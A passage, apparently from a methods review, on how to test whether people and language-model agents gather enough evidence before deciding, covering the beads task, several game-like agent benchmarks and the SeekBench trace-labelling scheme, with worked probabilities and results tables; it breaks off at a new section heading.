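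An evaluator can check that an agent understands the task by asking it a few questions about the rules, such as whether all the draws come from one source and whether it may keep drawing after the first. It is best to ask these in a separate run, since they could prompt the agent to draw more. The evaluator should also count answers that go against all the evidence the agent has seen, as at least four answers from patients in So and Kwok's study did.

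General cognitive ability is harder to rule out. So and Kwok's patients had about three years less education than the other two groups. *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* links haste to lower working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, but not to a dislike of uncertainty. According to *Evaluation of a brief online multi-index assessment for predicting increased psychotic-like experiences*, some evidence suggests that haste results from general cognitive impairment and does not contribute to psychosis. *Delusional Ideation, Cognitive Processes and Crime Based Reasoning* suggests instead that people's willingness to question their first intuition predicts how many beads they draw, and that delusional ideas do not. However, Pytlik and colleagues' patients scored lower on a vocabulary test than the healthy group, and the scores were not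 significantly associated with haste.

A weaker model may likewise stop early because it lost track of the evidence or couldn't work out what the evidence implied. Evaluators can check this by giving each model the same evidence all at once and seeing whether it reaches the right answer. If it still does badly, a low number of draws isn't the main problem. Keeping earlier observations in view, as most computer versions of the beads task do, reduces the load on memory.

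### What the participant stands to gain

Because the classic task states no rewards or penalties, participants have to supply their own. Some may want to finish and go home, and others may feel that asking for more beads makes them look slow. In the usual version, participants also save time by deciding early, because their decision ends the trial. Klevjer and Pfuhl removed that incentive from one of their tasks by making participants watch all ten fish even after they had decided.

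Ermakova and colleagues used their fish task, with its stated rewards and deductions, to compare 31 people with early signs of psychosis with 31 healthy people over four blocks of ten trials. In the first block, participants neither earned points for answers nor lost points for taking fish. Answers earned points from the second block on. Each fish carried a fixed deduction in the third block and a rising one in the fourth. Patients took fewer fish overall, but the difference between the groups shrank as the deductions grew. In the block with the largest deductions, participants took more fish than the ideal agent, so both groups could have taken fewer. Everyone did the blocks in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have contributed to the shrinking difference.

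An agent's instructions should therefore state the value of a right answer, the loss for a wrong one and the price of each draw. It's worth running the same items at several prices, because a test at one price can't show whether the agent takes price into account. An agent that makes three searches whatever the price will still make the right number at some prices.

### Who was in the room

Klevjer and Pfuhl report that of the 35 studies in a meta-analysis, only three clearly described the test conditions and 13 gave no information about them. Only two fully described how participants were paid. If researchers test patients one at a time in a clinic and students in a crowded computer room, the setting could create part of the difference between the two groups.

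Klevjer and Pfuhl tested students on the abstract beads task either alone or in groups of six to ten. Average draws didn't differ significantly, but more of the students tested in groups decided within one or two beads. Only students tested alone received money instead of course credit, so the group setting may not have caused the difference. In the fish version, the setting had no significant effect on either measure. A cut-off can evidently show a change that an average doesn't, which is another reason to report the distribution of draws.

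Testers can also influence people without meaning to. Taylor and colleagues suggest that an experimenter who expects a patient to decide early might cue them to do so, much as questioners cued the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic. Only three of the studies in Dudley and colleagues' review reported blinding.

An agent's prompt and harness can have the same effect on it as an experimenter has on a person taking the test. An instruction to "answer efficiently", a tool description that discourages repeated calls, or a visible step limit could change how many searches the agent makes. Evaluators should publish all of this text along with the model version and settings, and use the same conditions for every model they compare.

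### Two tests of haste that disagree

Balzan and colleagues found no significant correlation between haste on the beads task and haste on the box task, though we would expect one if both measured a general tendency to decide early. Students who decided within two beads opened more boxes than the rest. On the easier 80:20 versions, 2% of students asked for more than ten beads, while 64% opened more than ten boxes. The most delusion-prone students were no hastier than the least delusion-prone on the beads, and were more cautious on the boxes.

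One explanation is that people keep clicking in the box task because they can see how many boxes are left. Another is that people use different strategies from one task to the next. *Methodological limitations of jumping to conclusions tasks* (Doherty, Ross and Balzan, 2026) lists this problem alongside doubts about whether tasks with such tidy probabilities resemble everyday decisions. *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* (Esteves, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) places the beads task among tests of impulsive choice, but notes that researchers disagree about whether it belongs there.

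One test is therefore not enough to call an agent hasty in general. Researchers have given models similar tile and button tasks, but a model that stops too early on tiles may not stop too early when it searches the web. Evaluators should use several tasks that look different and check whether the models rank in roughly the same order on each. If they don't, evaluators should report a separate finding for each task.

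### One trial says little

Many clinical studies use only the first trial, partly because participants who see the same sequence again may recognise it. But whether a person looks hasty can depend on the sequence used. On So and Kwok's 85:15 sequence, a person who always stops when one colour leads by two stops at the second bead and counts as jumping to conclusions. On their 60:40 sequence, which goes back and forth at the start, the same person following the same rule stops at the eighth bead and looks patient.

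Differences between groups may also fade with repetition. Balzan and colleagues cite a brain-scanning study in which patients at risk of psychosis differed from healthy people only on the first trial. This is hard to reconcile with the larger differences that Dudley and colleagues found in studies with practice or repeated trials, but they combined the two in one category, so their result can't separate the effect of practice from that of repetition.

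People can be given the task repeatedly. Participants in *A Bayesian model of the jumping-to-conclusions bias and its relationship to psychopathology* (2023) completed 12 beads tasks with different sequences, ratios and instructions. These changes affected how confident they were when they decided, but not how many beads they drew. Esteves and colleagues report that mixing in distractor sequences makes the task more reliable.

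This problem is much easier to solve with agents, because an evaluator can generate new sequences and start each trial with an empty context, so the agent can't learn from earlier trials. The number of trials needs to be fairly large. If an agent stops early in half of 20 independent trials, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, and with 100 trials it is still about 10.

### Four explanations for deciding early

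Even if a test avoids all of these problems, a participant may still decide after one bead. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for this, which would call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Why the person stops | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low decision threshold | Moderate certainty is enough | The person gives a sensible probability, such as 85%, and stops |
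| Overweighting of single beads | One bead seems like strong proof | The probability the person gives is higher than Bayes' rule allows |
| High perceived cost | Another bead seems expensive | Stopping still follows the evidence, but at a smaller lead than the stated price justifies |
| Noisy choice | Stopping is partly random | Stopping varies when the evidence and price stay the same |

The number of draws alone cannot separate the first two. Bayes' rule treats each orange bead from the 85:15 jars as multiplying the odds by 0.85/0.15, or 5.67. Let w be the weight a person gives each bead, with w = 1 for correct weighting, and let τ be the amount of evidence they need, on a logarithmic scale. They stop at the first lead d for which

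d × w × ln(5.67) ≥ τ.

Doubling w has the same effect on when a person stops as halving τ, but we can tell the two apart by asking for a probability after the first bead. Someone who weights the bead correctly says 85%, and someone who counts it double says 97%.

A low threshold for deciding is also hard to tell apart from a high perceived cost of drawing beads, because a person who finds beads expensive *should* settle for less certainty. Varying the stated price helps separate the two, because a person who is weighing costs should draw more when beads become cheaper, while a fixed threshold does not change.

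Random errors in choosing when to stop are easy to mistake for haste because a trial ends the first time the person stops. If someone means to keep drawing beads but has a 10% chance of stopping by accident after each one, 41% of their trials will have ended by the fifth bead. When the best plan is to stop at once, the same randomness makes them draw too many beads.

### Fitting models to people's choices

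To separate cost from noise, Ermakova and colleagues fitted a model with a parameter for each. The model calculates the value of choosing either lake and of seeing another fish, using the same backward calculation that gives the optimal rule. A person's perceived cost, which may differ from the stated price, lowers the value of another fish. The model assumes people usually, but not always, take the best option. The probability of an action with value Q is proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the noise. When one of two options is worth 10 points more than the other, a person with T = 10 takes it 73% of the time, and a person with T = 50 does so 55% of the time.

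The fitting procedure finds the values of cost and noise that make the observed choices most probable. Ten trials per block is not much data for one person, so Ermakova and colleagues estimated each group's average and spread together with the individual values. In the block where fish were free and answers had no points attached, the fitted cost per fish was higher for patients than for healthy people. The evidence for a difference in noise was weaker (p = 0.07, against 0.007 for cost). Patients with more severe symptoms also had higher perceived costs.

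Moutoussis, Bentall, El-Deredy and Dayan had earlier applied this kind of model to people with chronic schizophrenia and found, contrary to their expectations, that noisy choice explained the difference better than perceived cost. The two results could both be right if, as Ermakova and colleagues suggest, noisy decisions become more important as the illness continues and other cognitive problems develop. The earlier data also came from the classic task, which has no stated rewards or prices, so cost is harder to estimate.

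Neither result rules out overweighting. Ermakova and colleagues' model assumes that everyone updates their beliefs correctly, so someone who overweighted each fish would probably appear reluctant to draw more. The 2023 Bayesian model tested weighting directly, using the probabilities people reported. People with more delusional ideas changed their beliefs less in response to the beads, and the differences in weighting didn't seem large enough to explain haste. But that model is limited because it gives everyone the same threshold for deciding, odds of three to one. With even starting odds, a single bead from 85:15 jars already exceeds that threshold, so under the model a person who weights evidence correctly should stop after one bead.

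With agents, an evaluator can check for noise without fitting a model. The harness can return an agent to the same point in a trial 50 times and record what it does next. If the agent stops 20 times and continues 30 times, its choice at that point is partly random. The evaluator can then repeat the procedure at a different price or after stronger evidence to see whether the proportion changes.

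## Testing evidence gathering in small controlled tasks

Small games with known odds give the cleanest measurements of how a language model gathers evidence. Because evaluators set the odds, they can calculate the best possible play and measure how far a model falls short of it. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are less useful for judging current models than the methods are for testing them.

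### The four-button task

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to people and to a wide range of models. The game has four buttons, A to D, and each press shows red or green. One button, picked at random, shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the button that favours red. A right answer earns 100 points, a wrong one loses 100, and presses don't affect the score.

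In each round, every button has an even chance of being unavailable, though at least one always remains. Pressing A out of habit looks the same as pressing A because the evidence favours it, until A is unavailable and the person has to choose a second-best button.

Each button starts with a probability of 25%. If the player presses A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises A's probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. If the player sees green, A's probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 3 × 0.5), or 6.25%. A red multiplies A's odds against any other button by 1.8 and a green divides them by five, so it takes nearly three reds to offset one green.

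Now suppose A has shown red, one press remains and all four buttons are available. Pressing A again raises the chance of a right final answer from 37.5% to 44.2%. Pressing B leaves it at 37.5%, because red would only tie B with A and green would leave A ahead, so the player can answer A either way.

The best policy is to press the available button with the highest posterior in every round and, after the last round, to name the button with the highest posterior. Guiomar and colleagues checked this by working backwards from the last round through all 490,314 possible tallies of reds and greens. A player who follows this policy is right 41.7% of the time in two-round games, 83.4% in fifteen-round games, and 67.8% on average over all lengths.

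In the library example, an agent went wrong by looking only for evidence about its favourite architect. Testing the favourite works better here because pressing A can count heavily against A, whereas a search for "Edwin Marsh" mostly returns pages that mention him, whoever designed the building. With a weaker bias or fewer missing buttons, the rule sometimes falls short of the best policy, though never by more than 0.23 percentage points in the settings that Guiomar and colleagues tried.

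### Splitting the shortfall in two

A player can fall short of 67.8% by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they showed. To separate the two, Guiomar and colleagues kept each player's presses and replaced only the final answer with the best one available from those presses. If S\* is the optimal success rate, S is the player's actual rate and S′ is the rate with the replaced answers, then

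S\* − S = (S\* − S′) + (S′ − S).

The first bracket is the sampling loss and the second is the inference loss.

In one 15-round game, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, made an inference error when its reasoning effort was set low. Button A had shown three reds and one green, C had shown five reds and two greens, and B and D had each shown one of each. By Bayes' rule, A was 44% likely to be the biased button and C only 29%, because C's second green outweighed its two extra reds. At low effort, the model noted that C had been red twice and answered C. At high effort, it tallied all 15 rounds and correctly answered A.

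Even the model's correct answer came from a doubtful method. It compared the share of reds, 75% for A and 71% for C, which happened to give the same answer as Bayes' rule. With this method, the model would also choose a button with one red from one press over a button with seven reds from eight, although the second is almost seven times as likely to be the biased one. An inference loss near zero therefore doesn't mean that the model calculated posteriors.

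### Results for people and models

Of the people who took part, 46 completed 100 games each. They were right about 61% of the time and lost far more to inference than to sampling. Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate reasoning a model writes before it responds. The table shows four of them, with losses in percentage points. Each success rate is the optimum minus both losses.

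| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort | 4.6 | 2.2 | 61% |
| Grok 3 mini, low effort | 6.2 | 1.7 | 60% |
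| Grok 3 mini, high effort | 4.5 | 2.0 | 62% |

Across the eight models, extended reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points on average and sampling loss by only 3.0. At high effort, most models drew better conclusions than people. Every model still had a higher sampling loss than people, although for Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini and the human players had similar success rates, but people mostly lost points at the end of the game, while the model mostly lost them while pressing buttons.

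Comparing the 10.9-point drop in inference loss with the 3.0-point drop in sampling loss exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because there was less sampling loss to remove. The eight models started with an average of about 8 points of sampling loss and 14 of inference loss, so reasoning removed over a third of the sampling loss and nearly four-fifths of the inference loss. At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence, yet its sampling loss was only 7.3 points. Even aimless pressing loses fairly few points in this game, so an evaluator should also report the sampling loss from random pressing to show how bad the figure can get.

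Reasoning helped the models' inference much more than their sampling. This was still true after Guiomar and colleagues removed games in which a model named an unavailable button, a mistake that the interface for people prevented. The gap also wasn't due to too little reasoning during sampling, at least for gpt-oss-20b. At high effort, it wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning in each sampling round and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

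The four-button task measures which evidence an agent looks for, not when it stops looking. The number of rounds is fixed and the player knows it, so a model that would quit after two presses if it could looks the same as one that would keep pressing. The task also uses only one set of odds.

Deducting points for each press and letting the player answer at any time could turn it into a stopping task. The optimal success rates can guide the size of the deduction. Going from four rounds to five raises the best success rate by 4.7 percentage points, so if each press loses the player 5% of the value of a right answer, the best fixed length is four rounds. With a 2% deduction, it is eleven. A player who can stop in response to the evidence would do better than with any fixed length, and the same backward calculation gives the exact optimum once "answer now" is an option in each round.

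### Tasks in which the agent chooses when to stop

*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) included a paid tile-sampling task that resembles the Information Sampling Task for people, but with numbers instead of colours. The player sees two rows of five covered tiles, each hiding a number from 0 to 100, and has to say which row has the higher average. At each step, the player can uncover a tile in either row or stop and choose.

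Rmus and colleagues compared 97 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on features such as the average number of tiles uncovered and how much that number varied. They measured how far each model was from people using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. GPT-5 was fairly close to people, at 0.27, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were far from them, at 1.15 and 1.26.

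These distances have no sign, so they can't show whether a model stopped too early. A model that stopped after two tiles could be as far from people as one that uncovered all ten. The agents may also not have known that each flip lost points. People read about this deduction, but the published prompt for the agents doesn't mention it, though the agents also saw screenshots of the task page, which may have shown it. If the agents didn't know about the deduction, uncovering every tile was the right choice, and it would have put them far from people.

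Rmus and colleagues measured distance from human behavior, which suits their goal of telling humans from machines. This measure doesn't show whether an agent gathers enough evidence, because people also stop at the wrong time. The same task would show this if it stated a penalty for gathering more evidence and used a known process to generate the numbers.

Nobody seems to have published a test of language models on the beads task. The most similar task is the Tiger problem, an old exercise in planning under uncertainty. An agent faces two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the safe door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues. *Convex Is Back* (2025) explains that in the simplest cases, the best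 policy is to listen until the probability that the tiger is behind one of the doors passes a threshold.

This is the 85:15 beads task with a stated point deduction for each listen, so the earlier arithmetic applies. If there is only one pair of doors, the agent should listen until one side leads by three, which earns an average of 5.2 points, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. In a long series of doors, a lead of two is better because the agent reaches the next pair sooner. It earns 1.08 points per step, compared with 0.98 for a lead of three. Opening at a lead of two is therefore too early when there is one pair of doors but correct in a long series, even though the evidence is the same.

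In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) ran a language model on a 20-step version of the task. They argue that ambiguous feedback leads such agents to commit too early, and that a separate program should calculate the posterior and show the model only that. They report better results with this setup than with a model that kept notes in words or one that saw only the latest sound.

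The experiment is weak evidence that language models are hasty. A model that sees only the latest sound can never be more than 85% sure which door is right, and opening a door at 85% loses 6.5 points on average, so the correct play is to listen for all 20 steps. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to include an agent with a full log of the sounds, which would have been the natural test, but they didn't have the budget. Their system prompt also told the model to choose the action with the highest immediate expected reward. With these payoffs, that instruction already sets a stopping rule, which is to open a door once the probability of being right passes 90%.

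*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied the opposite error in simulated laboratory decisions. It gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 one, three or five noisy measurements of a sample and let it accept the sample, reject it or continue working on it. Accepting a good sample scores 1, accepting a bad one scores −1, and rejecting scores 0. If the sample is good with probability p, accepting it has an expected score of 2p − 1, apart from a tiny deduction for labour. The simulation has only 42 equally likely hidden states, so p can be calculated exactly.

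In the main set of 1,200 decisions, there was never enough time left for another measurement, so a request to continue had the same effect as rejecting the sample. Without thinking enabled, Haiku lost an average of 0.268 per decision compared with the best choice, and 0.189 of this came from requests to continue when it should have accepted the sample. With thinking enabled, the average loss fell to 0.057, of which 0.043 came from these requests.

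Some of the errors that look like over-searching were probably arithmetic mistakes, because the prompt didn't state that time had run out. Haiku had to calculate this from a cutoff and the length of each action. Continuing was also never the right choice in this set, so a model that always answered immediately would lose nothing here, even if it would stop far too early when time remained. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost only 0.062 at its most restricted thinking setting on a separate set of decisions, so the weakness isn't common to all models.

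### Tasks with an attractive early option

An agent can also use every available step and still settle too soon on a mediocre option. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three environments to provoke this. Each has a good option that is easy to find and a better one that takes a wider search. The model gets a fixed number of queries, usually 36 or 48, and its score is its best result as a share of the highest possible.

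| Environment | What a query reveals | The attractive option | The better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | The height of a hidden curve at one point between 0 and 10 | Seven low hills | One narrow peak, at least four times as high |
| TreeSearch | The reward at one node next to those already explored | Branches that start high and then level off | Branches that start low and keep rising |
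| MaxSatSearch | How many of 120 hidden conditions a set of 15 true-or-false values satisfies | Small gains from changing a few values at a time | Four particular values that together satisfy 80 conditions |

In the third environment, the feedback doesn't show whether any of the four important values is right until all four are, and a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right. Until then, the score can't exceed one-third. Changing one value at a time from a bad starting point therefore doesn't reveal which of the four are right.

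For comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a short program for each environment that searches widely before it refines. The HillSearch program uses 80% of its queries on points spread over the whole range and the rest on points close to the best one so far. The MaxSatSearch program uses half of its queries on random guesses, then changes one value at a time. The TreeSearch program picks the next node at random, with higher odds for nodes whose parent had a high reward.

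These are scores with 48 queries, used either in one run or in four separate runs of 12, of which the best result counts.

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, four runs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 nano, one run | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano, four runs | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B, one run | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
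| Qwen3-4B, four runs | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Simple program, one run | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

With a single run, every model scored below the simple program in all three environments. Larger size helped little. For example, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, easily beat GPT-5 on TreeSearch. JafariRaviz and colleagues plotted a failed HillSearch run in which Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, tried a range of points in its first six queries and spent the other 42 around hills it had already found.

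The gap calls for some caution because the same people designed the traps and the programs, and a program that spends 80% of its queries looking widely suits a landscape with one narrow peak. GPT-5 also ran with its reasoning set to minimal, although medium reasoning didn't reliably help the smaller GPT-5 models. With it, GPT-5 mini dropped from 0.77 to 0.58 on HillSearch and from 0.64 to 0.54 on TreeSearch.

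The gains from splitting the budget are stronger evidence of wasted queries. In principle, four short runs can't beat the best possible single run with the same total budget, because the single run could make the same queries and remember all the results. If four short runs do better, the model must be using its later queries badly. Suppose a run of 48 queries succeeds 30% of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 15% of the time. Then at least one of four short runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. If a run of 12 succeeds only 5% of the time, that probability falls to 19%, which is worse than the single long run. Splitting usually helped in these experiments, but there were exceptions, such as GPT-5 on MaxSatSearch.

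The other remedy was to replace the history with a summary at regular intervals. With the best number of summaries for each environment, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. JafariRaviz and colleagues suspected that a long history misleads the model, but the HillSearch summaries also listed the largest unexplored gaps and included a question about whether the model was stuck near a local maximum. Those hints may account for most of the improvement there.

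Every run used its whole budget, so the models did not give their final answers early, although JafariRaviz and colleagues describe them as committing early. The failure was in how the models sampled, as in the four-button task, and counting queries would not have revealed it.

### Little Alchemy and "thinking too fast"

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on a commercial game, Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. Pan and colleagues gave each model 500 attempts and compared the results with records from 29,493 human players.

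| Player | Average elements found in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

DeepSeek-R1, which, like o1, was trained to reason at length before answering, came close to the human average. In the conference version of the paper, Pan and colleagues contrast R1's long, repetitive review of past attempts with GPT-4o's much shorter reasoning.

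The paper distinguishes two reasons for trying an element: uncertainty (the player hasn't used it much) and empowerment (it is likely to open up many further combinations). "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so a player who understands the words should prefer "human". People's choices reflected both reasons. Uncertainty influenced the choices of GPT-4o and the Llama models, but empowerment hardly did, while empowerment influenced o1's choices even more than people's. Making the models' choices more random led them to try more new combinations, most of which failed.

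To find out why, Pan and colleagues examined the layers that Llama 3.1 70B uses in sequence to process text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into separate features. The features that best tracked the model's choice and the uncertainty of an element appeared in layers 1 and 2, while the one that best tracked empowerment appeared in layer 72. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model chooses before the more useful information is ready, which is what they mean by thinking too fast.

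The explanation is interesting but unproven. A feature in layer 1 that correlates with the eventual choice doesn't show that the choice is final at that point, because every later layer can still change the output. In one of the paper's own experiments, switching off the empowerment feature made the model's choices reflect empowerment even less, which suggests that layer 72 had some influence. The "speed" here also concerns the layers within a single step, not how much evidence the model gathered, since every model had 500 attempts.

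Pan and colleagues also told GPT-4o to reason step by step, avoid repeats and look for elements with more potential. It then found 43 elements on average, but the test was too small to tell whether the improvement was real (p = 0.30). Directly adjusting the Llama model's features made it perform worse. Switching to a model with reasoning training was the only change they tried that clearly helped. However, the game's recipes are easy to find online, so part of o1's lead could come from memorization.

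### Designing a test of this kind

The classic beads task, in its usual wording, is a poor choice for testing a language model. The page *Jumping to conclusions* describes the whole procedure, and a model may well have learned from pages like it. The model may also have learned that psychologists regard early deciders as biased. If it recognises the test, it could request extra beads because a careful participant would.

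The story is easy to change without changing the mathematics. The jars could become two machines that leave a harmless mark on different proportions of their bolts, and the beads could become bolts from one crate. Unusual odds such as 83:17 also make it harder for an agent to recall a ready-made answer. Running the familiar and disguised versions side by side, with identical odds, prices and limits, shows how much the wording matters.

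A test that varies both the odds and the price of a draw is much harder to pass by luck. The table gives the best stopping rule for two pairs of jars with no limit on draws, with the average number of draws in brackets. Prices are fractions of the value of a right answer.

| Price per draw | 85:15 jars | 60:40 jars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Lead of 3 (4.2) | Lead of 4 (13.4) |
| 0.025 | Lead of 2 (2.7) | Lead of 2 (3.8) |
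| 0.05 | Lead of 2 (2.7) | Lead of 1 (1) |
| 0.20 | Lead of 1 (1) | Guess at once (0) |

Weaker evidence calls for many more draws when the penalty per draw is small, but fewer when it is large, because each draw then adds too little information to justify the penalty. An agent that always takes the same number of draws, or always waits for the same level of certainty, can't match this pattern. An agent that does match it is responding to both the strength of the evidence and the size of the penalty. Being thorough isn't enough to score well, because the best choice is to guess without drawing in one condition and to stop after a single draw in two others.

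The instructions should state the maximum number of draws. If the agent has to infer it, as the laboratory prompts required with time, the test measures arithmetic as well as the decision about when to stop. A limit well above the usual number of draws, such as 30 for the 85:15 jars, has almost no effect on the best stopping rule. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents plan around a limit can vary it, tell the agent each limit, and calculate the best stopping rule for each one.

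Finally, the test needs many seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random generator, and reusing it recreates the same hidden jar and order of beads. If every model gets the same seeds, none gets luckier evidence than the others. Even 100 games would be too few to detect a three-point difference in sampling loss, because the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 1,400 games, the smallest number that Guiomar and colleagues used for any model, the margin is about 2.6 points. Each model's games should also use different seeds, since 40 runs on one tree mostly provide information about that tree.

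Evaluators can save some of this effort by applying a stopping rule to their own work. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method that keeps running only the items whose results are still uncertain. On an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, it cut between 57% and 97% of the runs, depending on the setting, without changing the overall conclusions.

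## Scoring evidence gathering in open-ended search

On the open web, an evaluator can't use Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence an agent needed. The evaluator can instead have a person or a model judge the evidence in each trace, or write questions that require a known set of facts. Either way, what the agent knew before it searched can distort the result.

### Labelling the evidence in a trace

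*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a procedure for labelling the traces of search agents. An annotator first splits a trace into steps of reasoning, searching, evidence (the results that came back) and answering. The annotator then gives each set of results two yes-or-no labels. Results are clear if they deal with one subject and aren't vague, and sufficient if they seem to contain the answer to what the agent searched for. The evidence state is the number of yes labels: 0 (poor), 1 (partial) or 2 (good). The evaluator then works out how often the agent answers in each state. By this standard, the ideal agent always answers in state 2 and never in state 0 or 1.

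Here is a longer invented trace for the library question, which asks when the architect of the Harrow Lane Library was born.

| Turn | Search | Result | Clear | Sufficient | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Harrow Lane Library architect" | Opening hours of two libraries with that name, in different towns | No | No | 0 |
| 2 | "Harrow Lane Library 1911 architect" | A report of the opening ceremony that doesn't mention an architect | Yes | No | 1 |
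| 3 | "who drew up plans for Harrow Lane Library" | "Edwin Marsh (b. 1868) drew up plans for the library" | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | None (the agent answers 1868) | None | | | |

If the agent had answered after turn 1 or 2, Shao and colleagues would call it overconfident. Its actual answer is wrong, because the council built Ada Collin's design instead, but it still counts as well timed.

Three experts labelled 190 traces, with over 1,800 steps, in three rounds. They dropped or merged labels they often disagreed on, which reduced 12 labels to 8. Their overall agreement was 0.811 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the experts and language models given the same instructions was 0.754 for GPT-5, 0.731 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.693 for GPT-4.1. Shao and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to label 28,493 traces from seven question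 sets.

These figures average over several kinds of label, so they don't show how reliably the judge recognises sufficient evidence. A single mistake on that label can change the verdict on a whole trace. Suppose the judge wrongly labels 5% of inadequate results as good. A trace with three inadequate results then has a 14% chance of being counted as reaching good evidence, and a trace with ten has a 40% chance. An agent that searches longer would therefore look better even if it never found anything useful.

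### Results for small search agents

All the agents in the study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The base agent had ordinary instructions, the few-shot agent also had worked examples in its prompt, and four others were trained with reinforcement learning on search tasks. The answer score is F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but never answered | Answer score |
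|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.1% | 3.0% | 33.5 |
| Few-shot | 51.1% | 2.4% | 36.0 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 36.0 to 39.8 |
| – ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 39.8 |
| – Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 39.3 |
| – ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 38.3 |
| – DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 36.0 |

The trained agents gave far fewer unsupported answers than the base agent. Search-R1 gave the fewest, but it also failed to answer in nearly a fifth of traces despite having good evidence. An evaluation that counted only unsupported answers would have ranked it first by a wide margin.

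The third column doesn't measure over-searching. An agent that finds good evidence, runs ten more searches and then answers is not counted in either column. One ReSearch agent did something like this when asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother*. It retrieved a page naming Jack Dee as the winner, wrote that it still had to find the winner, and kept searching before it gave the right answer.

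The same paper reports that the trained agents answered before reaching good evidence in 76.5% of traces, which is hard to reconcile with the 35.3% figure. An answer ends the trace, so answering before reaching good evidence means never reaching it. The two figures would agree if 76.5% were a share of only the traces that never reached good evidence, which would then make up about 46% of all traces. Shao and colleagues don't say they calculated it this way. The abstract of the later conference version, *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2026), gives neither figure. The 35.3% figure is safer to cite because the paper defines it.

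### Sufficient for the query but not for the question

The judge's prompt contains the agent's search query and the results, but not the question the agent was trying to answer. In the HotpotQA example about Mother Love Bone, a search for the member who died would return Andrew Wood's name and earn a 2, even though the agent still had to find his earlier band. If the agent answered at that point, it would count as having waited for good evidence, so the rates in the table may understate how often agents stop too early on multi-step questions.

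The accuracy figures fit this explanation. When the trained agents answered with good evidence, they were right only 31.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% when they had no supporting evidence. Some of the errors made with good evidence must come from poor reasoning, but we would expect higher accuracy if "good" meant enough evidence to answer the question.

The mismatch also distorts the overall score, which Shao and colleagues call calibration error. For each evidence state, they take the gap between how often the agent answered and how often it should have, and weight it by the share of turns in that state. In the invented trace, suppose the answering turn keeps the state of the turn before it. Two of the four turns are then in state 2 and the agent answers in one of them, so its error is 2/4 × 1/2, or 0.25, even though it answered at the first opportunity. The real scores hardly differ,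 at 0.329 for the base agent, 0.317 for few-shot and 0.309 for the trained agents. Search-R1 scored 0.319, slightly worse than the few-shot agent, despite giving less than half as many unsupported answers.

An evaluator who adopts the procedure should show the judge the original question and everything the agent has retrieved so far. This also lets the judge recognize when two pages that are each insufficient alone are sufficient together. This change doesn't help with the library trace, where the page looks sufficient to anyone who hasn't seen the council's records.

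### When the agent already knows the answer

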